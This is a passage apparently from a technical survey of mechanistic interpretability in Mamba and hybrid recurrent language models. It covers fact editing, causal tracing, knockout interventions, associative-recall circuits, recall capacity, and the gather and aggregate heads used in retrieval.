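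A further analysis subtracted the separate effects of $y_t$ and $z_t$ from the effect of $o_t$, and a clear effect remained at the early site. The team attributed it to the output projection $W_o$, but $W_o$ is the same matrix in every run. Restoring $o_t$ is therefore equivalent to restoring $y_t$ and $z_t$ together, and the remainder has to come from multiplying them. Suppose both factors are 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Restoring either one alone raises the product from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, but restoring both raises it to 9, a gain of 8. The separate gains add up to only 4, so half of the total gain comes from the interaction between the factors. Early recall in Mamba probably depends on the recurrence and the gate acting together, an effect that researchers will underestimate if they patch one component at a time.

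### Rewriting a fact

ROME edits a single matrix. In a Mamba block, this could be the input projection $W_a$ (which feeds the convolution and the recurrence), the gate projection $W_z$, or the output projection $W_o$. The rest of the method is the same as in transformers. For $W_o$, the key is the gated recurrence output $y_t \odot z_t$ and the value is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

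Sen Sharma and colleagues tried all three matrices at every layer, using 2,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert that Meng and colleagues had built. They scored the edits in three ways:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. This is a low bar, since an edit passes if the new answer has a probability of 3% and the old one 2%.
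- **Generalization** applies the same comparison to paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Specificity** is the share of related facts about other subjects for which the correct answer is still more probable than the inserted one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.56.

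Edits to any of the three matrices could score well over a range of early and middle layers, but edits to $W_o$ scored best. Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in the early layers. Edits to $W_z$ suddenly became much less effective at some middle layers, even though the gate had looked like the closest match to a transformer's MLP. For both $W_z$ and $W_o$, the overall score and generalization fell after about layer 43, near where the subject's last token stops mattering in the patching results.

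The team suggests that editing $W_o$ works well because Mamba clearly separates the roles of its earlier and later layers. A simpler possible reason is that a change to $W_o$ goes straight into the residual stream at the subject's last token. The block multiplies a change to $W_z$ by the recurrence's output, and a change to $W_a$ has to pass through the convolution, the recurrence and the gate. In the original Mamba, $W_a$ also influences the step size and the write and read coefficients, so editing it can disturb what the layer stores about other tokens.

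These edits reveal little about where Mamba stores facts. Editing any of three matrices, at many layers, could insert the same facts, and these locations can't all be the main place of storage. The same problem exists in transformers, where *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that the layer where editing works best is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. Tracing a single fact is also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris identified layers 12, 16 and 20 of the same transformer. Averages over 400 facts and ten-layer windows should be more stable, but they can only support claims about broad regions of the network.

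A successful edit also may not remove the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single binary mask over the edited weights of transformers that reversed more than 70% of the edits in a test set. Edits with ROME and a related method evidently suppress the old answer without erasing it. If edits in Mamba work the same way, $W_o$ may simply be a convenient place to override an answer.

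### Extracting the answer with a linear map

Patching and editing don't reveal how the model gets from its representation of the subject to the answer. Earlier work on transformers had approximated this step, for a given relation $r$, by a linear map:

$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J \mathbf{s} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $F$ is everything the model computes from it to reach the answer. $J$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\mathbf{s}$, averaged over five example facts and reduced to a lower rank. $\beta$ is a scale factor and $b$ is an offset. Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the model still gives the right answer when the linear map replaces $F$.

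Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the layer, rank and scale by grid search. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, the approximation worked badly for relations with many possible answers. A single linear map therefore isn't enough for most relations in either architecture, and Mamba's recurrence doesn't seem to make the step noticeably less linear.

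### Two ways to block a token

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to cut single links in Mamba-2.8b's hidden attention matrix by subtracting one token's contribution from another's output. The model could often still use information from the blocked token, both when copying and when recalling facts, probably because of its short convolution. The convolution spans four tokens, so part of token $k$ also ends up in the vectors at the next three positions, each of which has its own link to later tokens. Removing these traces exactly is hard because the SiLU activation comes after the convolution.

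They therefore blocked all information passing from token $k$ to later tokens. Over a window of ten layers, they replaced $a_k$, the output of the input projection at that token, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Because the replacement comes before the convolution, nothing specific to token $k$ can reach neighbouring tokens within those layers.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to single links. They set individual entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero in every channel, over windows of nine layers, and argued that this simple version is good enough because it reproduces patterns known from transformers. The two interventions remove different things:

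| What token $k$ contributes | Zeroing the link to the last token | Averaging out $a_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to the last token through the recurrence | Removed | Removed |
| Traces in the next three tokens, left by the convolution | Kept | Removed |
| Information sent to tokens in between | Kept | Removed |
| Coefficients that set how much of the old state survives token $k$ | Kept | Changed |
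| Token $k$'s own gate and residual stream | Kept | Kept at first, but altered in later layers |

Neither intervention is exactly equivalent to knockout in a transformer. Averaging out $a_k$ disturbs the tokens between $k$ and the end of the prompt, which is why Sen Sharma and colleagues made no strong claim about the role of the last position. It can also change how well the state preserves tokens before $k$. Zeroing a link blocks only the direct route, so if the prediction survives, the information may have taken another route. If the prediction gets worse, the direct link must have carried something the model was using.

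A model can therefore lose some access to a token and still refer to it, so the two teams' results are compatible. The leak also matters less in Endy and colleagues' main experiment because they cut the links from all of the subject's tokens at once, so traces of the subject survive only in the first few tokens after it.

### How facts reach the last token

Endy and colleagues tested 672 facts that every model in their main comparison recalled correctly, so that differences in knowledge wouldn't distort the results. These models included the original Mamba, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model built on the original Mamba design. In all of them, cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the late-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. The same happened in Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of newer dense transformers.

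In the Mamba models, the most sensitive layers were about 70% of the way through the network. Sen Sharma and colleagues had tested 700 facts with their own method and found a drop when they blocked the subject's tokens in layers 43 to 48 of the 64 in Mamba-2.8b (67% to 75% of the way through). The patching results also changed from the early site to the late one there. The two ways of blocking a token have opposite weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that Mamba moves information about the subject to the end of the prompt in these layers.

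Sen Sharma and colleagues also found a drop when they blocked the subject's tokens in the earliest layers, where the model probably combines the pieces of a name. Blocking only the subject's last token caused the largest drop around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that the model must have recognized the subject by then to recall facts about it.

In its very early layers, GPT-2 depends on the links between the last token and the tokens that express the relation, such as "is owned by". This dependence then declines, whereas the Mamba models depend on these links only in later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking non-subject tokens in Mamba's early-middle layers lowered the right answer's probability by up to 50%, but they blocked what those tokens send to every later position, while Endy and colleagues cut only the links to the last one. Mamba may first combine the relation's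 words with one another and pass the result to the last token later, which would explain both results.

Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 was also sensitive to cutting the link from the first token of the prompt. Many transformers put spare softmax weight on the first token, but Mamba has no softmax.

Cutting the last token's link to itself over the last nine layers of the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues traced the jump to the final layer alone but did not explain it. The choice of facts may have contributed. The models already ranked the right answer first on every fact in the test, so any change that raised the probability of the top-ranked answer would also have raised the right answer's probability, even if the change had nothing to do with factual recall. Running the test on facts that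 the models get wrong would show whether this is what happened. Until then, a rise in probability after an intervention in the final layer is poor evidence about how the models recall facts.

Mamba's separate channels also allowed Endy and colleagues to run an experiment with no direct equivalent in a transformer. They sorted each layer's channels by learned decay, then cut the links from the subject to the last token in either the slowest-decaying third or the fastest-decaying third. Cutting them in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast channels had little or no effect.

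Much of this is predictable from the decay rates. With a step size of 1 at every token, a channel that keeps 99% of its state per token still has 95% of it after five tokens, but one that keeps 10% has only 0.001%. Because the step size depends on the token, a fast channel could preserve its state with very small steps, but evidently it doesn't do this enough to carry the subject to the end of the prompt. For links from the relation, the first token or the last token, the slow and fast channels gave similar results.

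### Whether left-to-right prediction explains the pattern

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest why Mamba and transformers are so similar. A model that reads from left to right can't recognize a subject until it reaches the subject's last token, and recognizing it helps with prediction from then on. They conjecture that this causes recall to concentrate at that token in any architecture, and they expect future left-to-right models to show the same pattern.

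Comparing Mamba with Pythia can't test this, because both predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models, which don't, provide a better test. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two of them, LLaDA and Dream, where every position can attend to the whole subject. Both had an early MLP site at the subject's last token, and edits worked best at that token. Dream could have inherited this pattern from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights its developers started from, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

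The strong form of the conjecture is therefore wrong, since the early site can develop without left-to-right prediction. A weaker form, that reading order makes recall more concentrated, may still be right. The early site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models than in left-to-right models of the same size, even for facts that both predicted with similar confidence. Reading order also limits what the subject's vector can contain. In a left-to-right model, the vector can't include information from words after the subject, whereas *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that diffusion models mix the relation's words into it in the first layer.

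The Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues tested also predict text from left to right, but they rely on early attention layers more than on MLPs to recall facts, so reading order doesn't determine which component matters most, either.

Hybrid models are an obvious test of the conjecture's prediction about new architectures. Recent experiments on them changed what a model stores while reading a prompt, rather than its weights. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, combined the stored attention keys and values from one prompt with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact stated in the first prompt, in the language the second had asked for. But recurrent memory can supply facts too. In four other hybrids, *The Key Handoff* (2026) found that replacing the memory of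 the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer changed the model's answer about a location.

Both studies concern facts stated in the prompt, whereas ROME changes facts learned in training. ROME works on the MLPs in transformers and on the recurrent layers' output projections in Mamba, so a researcher editing a hybrid with both would have to choose between them. Because causal tracing is a poor guide to that choice, the safest approach is to try edits in both places and compare how well they generalize.

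## Circuits for copying and lookup in recurrent models

Language models also copy names and look up associations that appear only in the prompt. Transformers do this with attention heads, while small Mamba models can do much the same within a single layer by applying the short convolution and then the recurrence.

### The indirect-object circuit

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) published the first circuit analysis of Mamba in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. In indirect object identification, the model should continue a prompt such as "Then, Ann, Ben and Cal went to the park. Ann and Cal gave a drink to" with "Ben", the name missing from the second sentence. They studied the 48-layer mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. They used prompts with three names because two-name prompts were too easy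 and gave misleading results.

For activation patching, they changed a name so that a different answer became correct. Replacing "Ben" with "Dan" makes the answer "Dan", and replacing the second "Cal" with "Ben" makes it "Cal". They measured the difference between the logits of the two answers, rescaled so that 1 matches the clean run and 0 the corrupted one. Patching the input to one layer at one position had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. Zeroing a layer's whole output also showed that the model needs both of these layers, although they could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy.

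Neither test shows whether a layer moves information between tokens or only processes each token in place. To find out, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted activations into a layer's convolution at every position. The recurrence comes after the convolution, so the layer could then pass on only corrupted information about other tokens. They started with all layers corrupted this way and restored one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this greedy search for each combination of prompt template and corruption. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to process tokens mostly in place. The search can miss layers that move the same information in both the original and corrupted prompts, because corrupting those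 layers changes nothing.

Names enter layer 39's recurrent state one token late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso noticed this when they compared what each token writes with the later states and found the strongest match at the token after each name. The shift could have come from an earlier layer or from layer 39's own convolution. To find out which, they patched the convolution's inputs separately for the current token, the previous one and the one before that. At the position after a name, the input that mattered came from the previous token, so layer 39's convolution makes the shift.

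They then used the shift to control the model's answer. For each name at each of the five positions where names occur, they averaged the recurrence's input at the next token over 50 to 100 prompts. When they subtracted the current name's average and added another name's, the model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. This suggests that layer 39 represents names roughly linearly.

Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but they worked much worse in the last two, where the names appear a second time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso concluded that an earlier layer must mark the repeated names, because the convolution reaches back only two tokens in this model. (Its weight for the third token back is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code.) But the convolution also takes in the word after a name, which may differ between the two sentences. The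 greedy search is better evidence that an earlier layer contributes, since it always needed layer 15.

The team mapped the rest of the circuit with a version of edge attribution patching that scores each connection separately at each token position, instead of adding up its scores over all tokens. They sorted the connections by score and searched for the smallest set that kept 85% accuracy. This set included connections from layer 39 at several positions, but removing those at every position except the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Layer 39 therefore reads the names from its state at the end of the prompt and writes the relevant result there.

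Edge attribution needed little adaptation because it relies on the residual stream, which both Mamba and transformers have. The circuit is incomplete because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not establish what the layers before 39 compute, or how the later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

### Associative recall: induction or direct retrieval

Associative recall is a simpler task, in which a model reads a list of key–value pairs and must then give the value for one of the keys. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", the answer is 3. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on lists of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They compared several architectures at widths from 16 to 256.

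To see how each model finds the answer, they replaced the relevant key with a different one, which removes the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at a single position, at the input to the second layer. If the probability of the right answer recovers, the position shows how far the lookup has got after one layer:

- **Value:** the first layer has attached the key to its value, and the second layer will use this to find the value. This is induction.
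- **Query** (the key repeated at the end): the first layer has already fetched the answer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- **Key:** the first layer has moved nothing useful, and the second layer will do the whole lookup.

The best average probability of the right answer was 100% for attention, 98.9% for Based and 90.3% for Mamba. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. At width 256, the models divide clearly into two groups:

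| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet, the ungated relative of Gated DeltaNet, retrieve the answer in the first layer. Mamba should therefore need only one layer. One-layer Mamba did get 96.25% of answers right, more than the two-layer version's 91.25%, while one-layer attention failed. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, also found that one-layer Mamba can solve a version of the task with several queries if the learning rate is well tuned. One-layer attention showed a sudden change in its loss during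 training, but its accuracy did not improve.

### The convolution makes the association

Direct retrieval seems to conflict with the rule that induction takes two layers. Mamba must associate each key with its value, and the short convolution is an obvious candidate for doing this because it mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the recurrence.

Arora and colleagues tested this by training Mamba models with convolutions of different widths. The models failed at associative recall with no convolution or with a width of 1, which covers only the current token. They succeeded once the width was 2 and the convolution included the previous token.

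The team then corrupted the key again, but restored the output of the convolution inside a block. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the next key recovered the correct answer. In "A 2 C 3", for example, the information that links A to 2 is at C. In the remaining model, the second layer moved information about the key to the position of its value.

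Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction. The convolution associates the key with the value, and the recurrence in the same block retrieves the value later. Their first test missed this because it covered only the residual stream between layers, where the association never appears before the lookup is complete. The two-layer rule therefore arises because an attention layer has only one token-mixing operation, whereas a Mamba block has two in sequence.

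The result also shows that patching only the inputs and outputs of layers can mislead comparisons between architectures. Patching inside the block shows the same two steps in Mamba and attention, although the coarser method makes them appear to use different algorithms.

### The off-by-one pattern

Mamba models trained on ordinary text also combine neighbouring tokens and store the result one position late. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found this in mamba-130m in *Towards Universality*, which mainly compared SAE features across architectures. They used path patching, which replaces an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. Their test sequences had the form A, B, ..., A, where induction predicts B, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart.

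They traced the circuit backward in three steps. First, they replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with its value from a run with a different B. In layer 17 of 24 (numbered from 0), this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10 points. The effect was at most about 2 points in layer 20 and almost zero in most other layers.

Next they looked for the token at which B enters layer 17's state. Patching the recurrence's input at B changed the logit by at most 0.01, but patching it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17 points. They then patched the convolution's inputs and found that the convolution brings both A and B to that later token. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one". They also saw it on the indirect-object task, where names enter the state at the following token.

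In all three studies, information enters the recurrence one token late. It enters at the token after the value (the "next key") in associative recall, at the token after B in Wang and colleagues' study, and at the token after the name in layer 39 of mamba-370m. Patching shows that the two pretrained models use the convolution to carry information forward, but not that they need it to learn the tasks. Arora and colleagues' training experiments do show that small models need it for associative recall. In the indirect-object circuit, the convolution carries a name forward even though the task does not require pairing it with a neighbouring token, so the delay may be a general property of Mamba rather than part of induction.

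The delay isn't necessary, either. A width-2 convolution at the next key covers the value but not the key before it, so a Mamba model with this width has to make the association at the value. Arora and colleagues' models could still learn the task at that width. It is unknown why wider convolutions usually lead to a delay.

The delay also makes knockout less reliable in Mamba, where the convolution already lets information bypass a cut link. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, cutting only the link from B to the second A would have almost no effect.

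### When the convolution does too much or too little

Mamba sometimes carries information between tokens almost entirely through the convolutions of successive layers, rather than through the recurrence. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained Mamba on sequences containing a number followed by two symbols, each standing for a function to apply to the number. They cut the recurrence's links from the number and both symbols to all later tokens, and the answers barely changed. They then replaced the convolution's outputs at those later tokens with outputs from a sequence with a different pair of symbols. For nearly all pairs, the model gave the answer for the substituted pair.

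This reliance on the convolution makes it harder for Mamba to match a sequence with its reverse. A convolution gives each relative position its own weight, so it blends "1, 2, 3" differently from "3, 2, 1". Chen and colleagues showed models several orderings of three numbers, followed by one of them in reverse, and asked which ordering it matched. Transformers learned this easily, but Mamba struggled. Its performance improved greatly when the team added a path around the convolution and information about token positions, so the recurrence can evidently make the match when it receives the tokens unblended.

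A short convolution also has limited reach, and related words in natural language are often further apart than a key and its value. To test this, Arora and colleagues devised Associative Treecall, which generates strings from a random grammar (a set of rules that expand symbols into sequences of other symbols). The last symbol a rule produces is the "parent" of the others, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. Other rules can insert symbols between the two, so the distance between them varies.

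Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width. With its usual convolution it still used direct retrieval, but it could also learn the task without the convolution. At width 256, this version gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. In this version, restoring activations at the value brought back most of the lost performance, so the model had learned two-layer induction, in which one recurrence makes the association and the next uses it. Studies of retrieval in large pretrained models seem to conflict with the one-layer results, and Arora and colleagues suggest that two-layer induction may explain induction-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural language.

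The scores on Associative Treecall partly reflect memorization, because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others. When 20% of the possible pairs were held out of training, the widest attention model was 95.6% accurate on familiar pairs but only 68.1% accurate on new ones. All the architectures did worse on new pairs, though patching showed that most of them, including Mamba, used the same mechanism for both.

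### Recall as hashing

These experiments don't show how many associations a fixed-size state can hold. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a simplified Mamba by comparing its state to a hash table, which stores items compactly under scrambled versions of their keys. The model has one layer, a convolution of width 2, and no gate, activation function or decay, so new inputs are added to its state and old ones don't fade.

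Suppose first that each token $e_t$ has its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. The convolution gives the recurrence both the previous token and the current one. The recurrence stores the current token as a value, under the previous token as its key. When a query $q$ arrives, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{\tau} e_\tau \,\langle e_{\tau-1},\, q\rangle$$

where $\langle e_{\tau-1}, q\rangle$ is 1 if the token before $e_\tau$ matches the query and 0 otherwise. For "A 2 C 3 C", only the token 3 comes after a C, so the sum is 3. This circuit makes no errors, but its state needs a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary.

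A practical model has to compress the table. It represents values with $D$ numbers and keys with $N$ numbers, where $D$ is the model's width and $N$ its state size. Different tokens then overlap slightly, so each stored pair that doesn't match the query adds a little noise. Because the errors have random signs, they partly cancel. Koren and colleagues derived the probability of a correct answer:

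$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the number of stored pairs, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant $a$ is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several.

With $D = 64$, $N = 16$, 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives about 97% accuracy for a single query. Doubling the number of pairs lowers this to 81%, as does halving $N$. Increasing the vocabulary almost fiftyfold, to 50,000 words, lowers it only to 84%. In general, the product $ND$ has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The team also proved that no model with a fixed-size state can do fundamentally better.

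To check that trained models use this mechanism, they projected the state of a trained linear model back onto the vocabulary. The state looked random, but the projection recovered the table of keys and values from the prompt. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, had earlier constructed a solution by hand. According to Koren and colleagues, that solution needs a separate state coordinate for every possible key. Trained models need fewer, as one with $N = 32$ handled 512 possible keys perfectly.

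Koren and colleagues also removed parts of a full one-layer Mamba, retraining it each time. Accuracy stayed at 100% without the decay, the gate and the activation function, and with the convolution cut to width 2. At width 1, accuracy fell to 6%, the level expected from guessing among the 16 values in the prompt. The model still stored which values it had seen, but not which keys they belonged to.

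The formula closely matched the accuracy of linear models trained with many combinations of $D$ and $N$. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the team refit $a$ to about half its original value. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew.

The formula also describes what a model can store, not what training usually achieves, because the team reported the best of several training runs for each size. For Arora and colleagues' widest Mamba, the formula gives almost perfect recall if the state size was 16, Mamba's default, yet that model reached only 90.3%. Adding a second layer also lowered that model's accuracy, although an extra layer should only add capacity. Both results suggest that training limited the model's recall. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) reached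 a similar conclusion in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*. They started Mamba's training from weights that make its layers act more like attention, which made copying and associative recall much easier to learn.

Koren and colleagues also tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random letter strings paired with numbers. Accuracy fell with longer lists, as the theory predicts, and the largest model did best. But the smaller models did not rank consistently by size, so the formula can't yet predict how much a particular pretrained model will recall.

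## Retrieval in large recurrent and hybrid models

A small Mamba model can look up an association within a single block. The large pretrained transformers and Mamba models that researchers have examined split the lookup across two layers, and a few heads perform most of it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found this pattern in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* while investigating why recurrent models do badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, even when they match transformers on other knowledge tests.

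### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Each MMLU question comes with four lettered options. To answer correctly, the model needs the relevant knowledge and must also find the right option in the prompt and output its letter. Many other knowledge tests don't require the model to pick out a letter, because they use the probability it assigns to the full text of each answer.

Bick and colleagues explain the lookup with two kinds of head. A gather head condenses a segment of text into its last token. For the option "B. Access Point", it copies information from the letter and the words into the newline that follows. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt only has to compare the summaries at the four options' newlines, and it reads mainly from the one that fits the question.

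The team's main comparison covers four models:

- **Llama-3.1-8B** is a dense transformer.
- **Falcon-Mamba-7B** uses the original Mamba layer.
- **Llamba-8B** is a Mamba-2 model that its developers trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B.
- **Zamba-2-7B** is a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

They first removed Llama's 32 layers one at a time from the end. Scores on six knowledge benchmarks fell steadily, but MMLU stayed roughly level until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0), when it dropped sharply. They then kept layers 0 to 17 and removed single layers from this smaller model. Removing either layer 16 or 17 greatly lowered the MMLU score but barely affected the knowledge benchmarks. Finally, they disabled every head in those two layers except one gather head and one aggregate head, and the pruned model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Without the gather head it scored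 24.4%, and without the aggregate head 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

The pruned model scored 39% on the knowledge benchmarks, against about 69% for the full model, and the team concluded that MMLU mainly measures retrieval. But retrieval alone can't identify the right option, so the pruned model must still know many of the answers. Removing the upper layers may have damaged its ability to assign sensible probabilities to whole sentences, which it needs for the knowledge benchmarks but not for MMLU's one-letter answers.

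A single head also matters less in the full model. The unpruned Llama correctly looked up a key in a list of 20 pairs 85.6% of the time. Disabling the gather head lowered this to 76%, and disabling the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The pruned model's fall from 66% to 25% therefore overstates how much the full model depends on either head, probably because pruning removed later layers that could compensate.

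Each Mamba-2 head and each channel of the original Mamba has its own hidden attention matrix, although Mamba models have no attention heads. In the pruned Llamba, one gather head and two aggregate heads were enough to score 58.9% on MMLU. Accuracy fell to 42.2% without the gather head, 38.0% without the aggregate heads and 29.8% without any of the three. In the pruned Falcon-Mamba, four channels in each of two layers were enough to score 52.3%, and disabling all eight lowered accuracy to 25.0%.

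To check that these heads work as described, the team restricted their matrices so that gather heads could link only tokens within the same option and aggregate heads could read only the options' last tokens. MMLU accuracy did not fall. Llamba's heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, so it may have inherited the mechanism from Llama. Falcon-Mamba is therefore better evidence that recurrent models develop the mechanism on their own.

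### Why recurrent models do this less well

Llama's gather and aggregate heads put most of their weight on the right tokens. In the Mamba models, the weights are smoother and extend to neighbouring tokens, so a gather head mixes in text from outside the option and an aggregate head retrieves other information along with the summary.

Part of the reason is how the layers compute their weights. Softmax exponentiates the match between a query and a key, whereas Mamba-2 uses the match itself, multiplied by the decays. If the right newline has a match of 6 and the token next to it has a match of 4, softmax gives the newline $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight as its neighbour. Mamba-2 gives it only 1.5 times as much, apart from a small difference in decay. The short convolution probably blurs the weights further, because it makes the vectors of neighbouring tokens more alike.

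Recurrent models seem to make up for this by using more heads. With a single aggregate head, the pruned Llama reached 98% of the full model's MMLU score, while Llamba needed two heads to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%. Disabling the 30 heads most important for retrieval lowered the full Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, but the full Llamba's only from 60.7% to 58.1%.

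Bick and colleagues then tested whether attention would fix the problem. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, and assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Putting Llama's original layers back one at a time mostly had no effect or made performance worse. The exception was layer 17, which raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring one aggregate head in that layer raised it to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%.

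Restoring one head recovered about a third of the gap, and restoring two recovered half, a large gain for so small a change. But this result doesn't fully support the team's claim that the gap lies in just a few heads. Llamba scores 60.7% without any attention, so training the layers together helped more than restoring the two heads did. Some of the gap in the assembled model must have come from layers that didn't work well together.

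The team attributes the weakness to the fixed size of the recurrent state. However, *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) shows that Mamba can also fail at retrieval when the question comes before the text. The model could then store only the relevant information and ignore the rest, so state size can't be the whole explanation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) explains that we also can't tell from accuracy alone whether a recurrent model failed to store a fact or failed to read it back.

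### Do small models use a different mechanism?

These results seemed to conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who at first reported induction in small attention models but direct retrieval in small Mamba models. Bick and colleagues attributed the difference to the setting, since they had studied large pretrained models on natural benchmarks, while Arora and colleagues had trained models with at most three layers on synthetic tasks. Bick and colleagues still consider synthetic tasks useful for learning what an architecture can express.

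Arora and colleagues later found that Mamba's short convolution makes the association, which removes most of the conflict. The two teams now agree that retrieval has an association step and a lookup step, and differ only over where the association happens. The different tasks they used can explain this remaining difference. A convolution easily reaches from a key to the value next to it, but an MMLU option is often longer than the four tokens that a convolution spans, so the recurrence has to gather at least some of the information. This also fits with Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba models without the convolution learned two-layer induction on Associative Treecall.

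Bick and colleagues removed whole layers and heads, so their results can't separate the effect of a block's convolution from that of its recurrence. They acknowledge that pruning works poorly when the two steps occur in distant layers, and recommend activation patching for such cases. Patching the convolution and the recurrence separately in Falcon-Mamba would show how much each contributes to gathering.

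### What attention and recurrence each do in a hybrid

In hybrid models, the attention layers seem to learn the aggregation step during training. Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in Zamba-2-7B from attending from the last position to earlier tokens, and left all the Mamba-2 layers intact. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

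Developers can use this concentration to decide where to keep attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B that keeps the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and converts the other 492 to recurrent heads. Of the 20 attention heads, 11 were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads, partly because the developers chose the 20 for their role in retrieval. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used patching to choose which heads should keep full attention. With seven recurrent heads for every attention head, its model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

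To test what each kind of memory retains from a prompt, Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a text, then erased either the attention memory or the recurrent state before asking about the text. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items when they had only the attention memory, but retrieved none when they had only the recurrent state.

The recurrent state did carry some instructions. Models with only this state followed instructions in the text to answer in French 70% to 80% as well as usual. Models with only the attention memory could name French as the requested language but answered in English. The recurrent state also preserved a vague sense of what the text was about. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this state tended to report wrongly that "sleep" had been in the list.

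There are theoretical reasons to combine the two memories. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, studied a task in which a model reads $n$ bits $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, then learns a position $j$ and has to compute

$$Y_j \oplus (Y_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus Y_n)$$

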